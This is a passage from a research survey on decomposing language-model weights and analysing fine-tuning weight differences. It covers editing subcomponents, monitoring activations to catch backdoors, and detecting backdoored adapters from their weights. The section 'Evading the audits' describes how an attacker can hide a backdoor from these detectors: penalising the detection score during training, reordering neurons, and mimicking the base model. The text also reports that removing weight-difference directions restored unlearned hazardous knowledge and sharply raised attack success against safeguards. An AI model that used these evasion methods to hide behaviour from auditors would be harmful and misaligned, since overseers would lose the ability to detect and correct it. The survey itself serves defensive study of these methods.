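
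### Rewriting one subcomponent

Bushnaq and colleagues edited their four-layer transformer by hand so that it would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, as in ":o". Replacing tokens by a fixed rule wouldn't work, because a colon usually isn't the start of an emoticon. But VPD had found six subcomponents in the output matrix of the third MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all on the same character elsewhere. The researchers picked one of them, kept its read vector v and replaced its write vector u:

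W′ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ

Here û is the unembedding direction for the token "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula replaces the old piece, uvᵀ, with −αûvᵀ. The minus sign compensates for this subcomponent's activation, v · x, which is negative on emoticons. If v · x = −2 and α = 3, the new piece writes 6û, which raises the score of "o".

They measured side effects as the KL divergence between the edited and original models' predictions. They computed this for the 20 tokens on either side of each token where the subcomponent is important, and separately for tokens from the whole dataset where it isn't important. For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs) on the same matrix to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while changing the surrounding predictions as little as possible.

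With 10 training examples, the LoRAs had fewer side effects near emoticons than the hand edit, but more across the dataset. With 947 examples, they did better than the hand edit on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues call their example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They think such edits are promising where labelled examples are scarce or people need to understand the change. The hand edit needed no training examples, although the decomposition behind it used a great deal of text.

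### Fine-tuning a single number

An experiment from August 2026 used the same model and decomposition to destroy the model's ability to predict German. It multiplied selected subcomponents by scale factors, which all started at 1, and trained only those factors. The aim was to raise the loss on German to about 10.83, the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1.

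The first version trained the factors of 16 subcomponents. It did better than LoRAs with very little German training text, but worse with more. Thirteen of the 16 subcomponents had labels that described foreign languages in general, and only one label mentioned German alone, which may explain this version's side effects. Training only the factor for that subcomponent met the target with about four tokens of German, compared with 32 for LoRAs on all 24 matrices. The best solution reversed the subcomponent's sign.

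By mistake, the penalty for side effects covered only English. The LoRAs and the 16-factor version often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian as well. The single factor left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian. Judging by the texts on which the subcomponent is active, it doesn't seem to be purely German. A LoRA restricted to the same matrix damaged all three languages, so the choice of matrix alone doesn't explain why the single factor was more selective.

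The saving in data is smaller than it looks, because both VPD and whoever labelled the subcomponents had already processed German text. The experiment also didn't include an activation-based method, such as adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, so it can't show whether parameter components were necessary.

### Deleting pieces from larger models

Cao and colleagues tested edits on the same GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen matrices they had used to compare interpretability. They chose target features from the sparse autoencoders they had trained on each matrix's output, then subtracted from the weights the pieces that seemed to affect those features most. An edit's score is the change in the target features divided by the change in all the others. The table shows each score divided by the score of an edit that removed the same number of random pieces, so 1 means no better than chance.

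| Method and number of targets | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD, one feature | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder, one feature | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD, one feature | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ASPD, sets of up to 50 features | 2.8 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| Transcoder, sets of up to 50 features | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| VPD, sets of up to 50 features | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

ASPD's large lead over the transcoder on Qwen comes mostly from dividing each score by a random-edit baseline. Before that division, the scores for one feature were 0.053 for ASPD and 0.050 for the transcoder, so the two were about equally selective. Both scores are low because the target features accounted for only a small part of the total change. One likely reason for ASPD's low score is that ASPD switches its pieces on and off, but an ordinary weight matrix has no such switches, so subtracting a piece also affects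 inputs on which ASPD had it switched off.

VPD did no better than random edits on any of the three matrices, although its edits to the four-layer model had succeeded. The cause may be depth, the use of single matrices or the settings, which could also explain VPD's low interpretability scores on these matrices. The test measured only changes in features, so it doesn't show whether any of the edits would usefully change what the models write.

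### Monitoring along weight differences

Many fine-tuned models have a public base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives the difference ΔW, which contains everything fine-tuning changed. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied SVD to ΔW for the attention and MLP output matrices in every layer. They kept the 20 write vectors with the largest singular values from each matrix and monitored the cosine similarity between these vectors and the model's activations. Their monitor records the highest and lowest similarities on ordinary conversations, flags any input with a similarity outside this range, and then widens the range to include it.

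False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more inputs. If normal inputs arrive in random order, the nth has a 1/n chance each of setting a new maximum and a new minimum along a given direction. With t directions, the chance that it triggers a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 monitored directions, so the bound falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs.

The table shows how often the monitor had flagged, by the end of the model's answer, a backdoor in use or a question about a topic that the model had been trained to forget. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger.

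| Fine-tuned models | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added with LoRA, four kinds | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor with several triggers, added with LoRA | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoors added by full fine-tuning, three kinds | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoors added by poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Model trained to forget Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
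| Model trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Model trained to block harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.7% to two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary conversations. Such words widen the range that the monitor treats as normal. The result was much better with different trigger words.

They also used the method to audit popular models, by examining which of a million conversations were most extreme along each direction. In Qwen, 26 directions had labels mentioning emojis, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But the lack of a direction for a topic is only weak evidence that the topic is missing from the training data. Political content made up 2 to 4% of the OLMo fine-tuning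 data they sampled, and no direction had a label mentioning politics.

### Finding a backdoor before anyone uses it

The monitor can't detect a backdoor until someone enters the trigger, so screening a model before release requires evidence from ΔW itself. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on 20 statistics of each adapter's attention weights, such as the largest singular value's share of the total. In each of three model families, it flagged all 50 backdoored adapters in the test set and none of the 50 clean ones. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, using simple measures of the size of the weight changes in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

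The classifier raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%, which would be too high for screening thousands of adapters. It also needed 500 labelled adapters for each model family, and their backdoors used the same two triggers as those in the test set. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that detectors of this kind can get worse as models get larger. In one case, the probability of ranking a backdoored adapter above a clean one fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion.

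Khilar tries to read the trigger from the weights by measuring how strongly ΔW in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are of little use, because they had a correlation of 0.78 even between two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes. A token that scores 2 would stand out if its clean scores averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a token that scores 5 would be ordinary if its clean scores averaged 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

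One method looks for backdoor triggers by ranking tokens using some of a model's weights. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with about 360 million weights each, and flagged none of six clean models. But resetting all the weights it uses to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. Those weights therefore help identify the trigger, but they are not the mechanism that responds to it, or at least not the only one.

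An auditor can also look for the hidden behaviour instead of its trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, projected singular vectors of ΔW into the vocabulary, after correcting for the average effect of later layers. In 11 of 12 settings with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, a word naming the behaviour was among the top ten tokens. An auditor wouldn't know which word to look for, so this figure isn't a detection rate.

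Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the trigger as high in a control as in the backdoored model. A high rank may therefore mean only that fine-tuning taught the model to recognise a phrase, so an auditor still has to check whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

Training the suspect model to describe its own changes gives a more readable answer. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* trained an adapter on 4,660 models with hidden topics and tested it on 100 new ones. Its descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the models' answers to 20 ordinary questions. Scores stayed above 4.5 when the models had a kind of trigger absent from training. But an adapter trained to report hidden topics was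 essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa.

### Evading the audits

An attacker who knows the detection method can often evade it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method no longer found the trigger, but the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on normal questions didn't change. Petrowitsch and colleagues defeated methods based on ΔW by reordering neurons. This doesn't change the model's function, but each neuron's weights are then subtracted from those of a different neuron in the base model, and the resulting differences obscure those from fine-tuning. Matching the neurons before subtracting might undo this attack.

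Activation-based and output-based methods resisted the reordering, but they failed when the attacker trained the backdoored model to behave like the base model on ordinary text. This training barely affected the best weight-based method. Using both kinds of method would therefore force an attacker to defeat both, which an attacker could still attempt. Khilar also cites proofs that, for certain networks, an attacker can construct backdoors that no efficient method can detect from the weights. These proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly, so they may not apply to backdoors learned from poisoned data.

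### Proposed uses

None of these audits used APD, SPD or VPD. As future work, Bushnaq and colleagues propose applying VPD to a weight difference, and Cao and colleagues propose combining ASPD with methods that compare two models' activations.

**Finding dormant behaviour** would require a decomposition that gives a mechanism its own piece without data that activates it. VPD doesn't do this, even when applied only to ΔW. Removing a backdoor's weights wouldn't change the model's output on texts without the trigger, so VPD's objective wouldn't favour keeping those weights together. SVD doesn't need the trigger, and the audits show that its directions can reveal a backdoor when a base model is available. Behaviour learned in pretraining has no base model to subtract, except perhaps an earlier saved copy of the model.

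**Removing knowledge or capabilities** depends on choosing pieces that contain all of the relevant knowledge and little else. The German experiment and the edits to sports facts in GPT-2 small give some evidence that pieces can be this selective. Deleting low-curvature weights removed memorised text but also harmed arithmetic. VPD's ablation requirement would help limit side effects if it held for every combination of ablations, but long adversarial searches find combinations that violate it in the decomposition of the four-layer model.

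There is less evidence that an edit can remove all the knowledge. Models can stop showing knowledge that is still in their weights. Zhong and Raghunathan took a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge and removed directions found in ΔW from its activations, which restored 77% of its original biology score. A similar intervention and a short addition to the prompt raised the success rate of attacks on another model's safeguards from 9.6% to 82.1%. The German edit would be even easier to reverse, since setting one factor back to 1 restores the model.

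Bushnaq and colleagues think better edits are possible. They suggest training LoRAs that can read or write only along the vectors of chosen subcomponents, and decomposing a model on just the texts relevant to an edit, which might also take much less compute.

**Reading gradient updates during training** would mean describing each update in terms of known subcomponents. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix, uᵀGv is the rate at which the loss changes as the piece uvᵀ is scaled up. The German experiment used this quantity to train its scale factors. To describe a full update, the pieces would have to span most of the change and keep their meaning as training continues. The 9,972 pieces in use in the four-layer model span less than 0.04% of the dimensions of the weights they decompose. Real gradients are far from random, so the pieces may capture a much larger share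 of them, but Bushnaq and colleagues propose this use without measuring that share.

**Predicting behaviour on new inputs** requires explanations that remain correct when combined and an account of how pieces interact at the nonlinearities. VPD uses ablation tests to pursue the first, with partial success, but its attribution graphs don't provide the second. The German subcomponent's label correctly suggested that French and Spanish would survive the edit, but it didn't indicate that Italian would be affected. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction of errors in closing nested lists was more detailed, but it relied on a model trained to have sparse weights.
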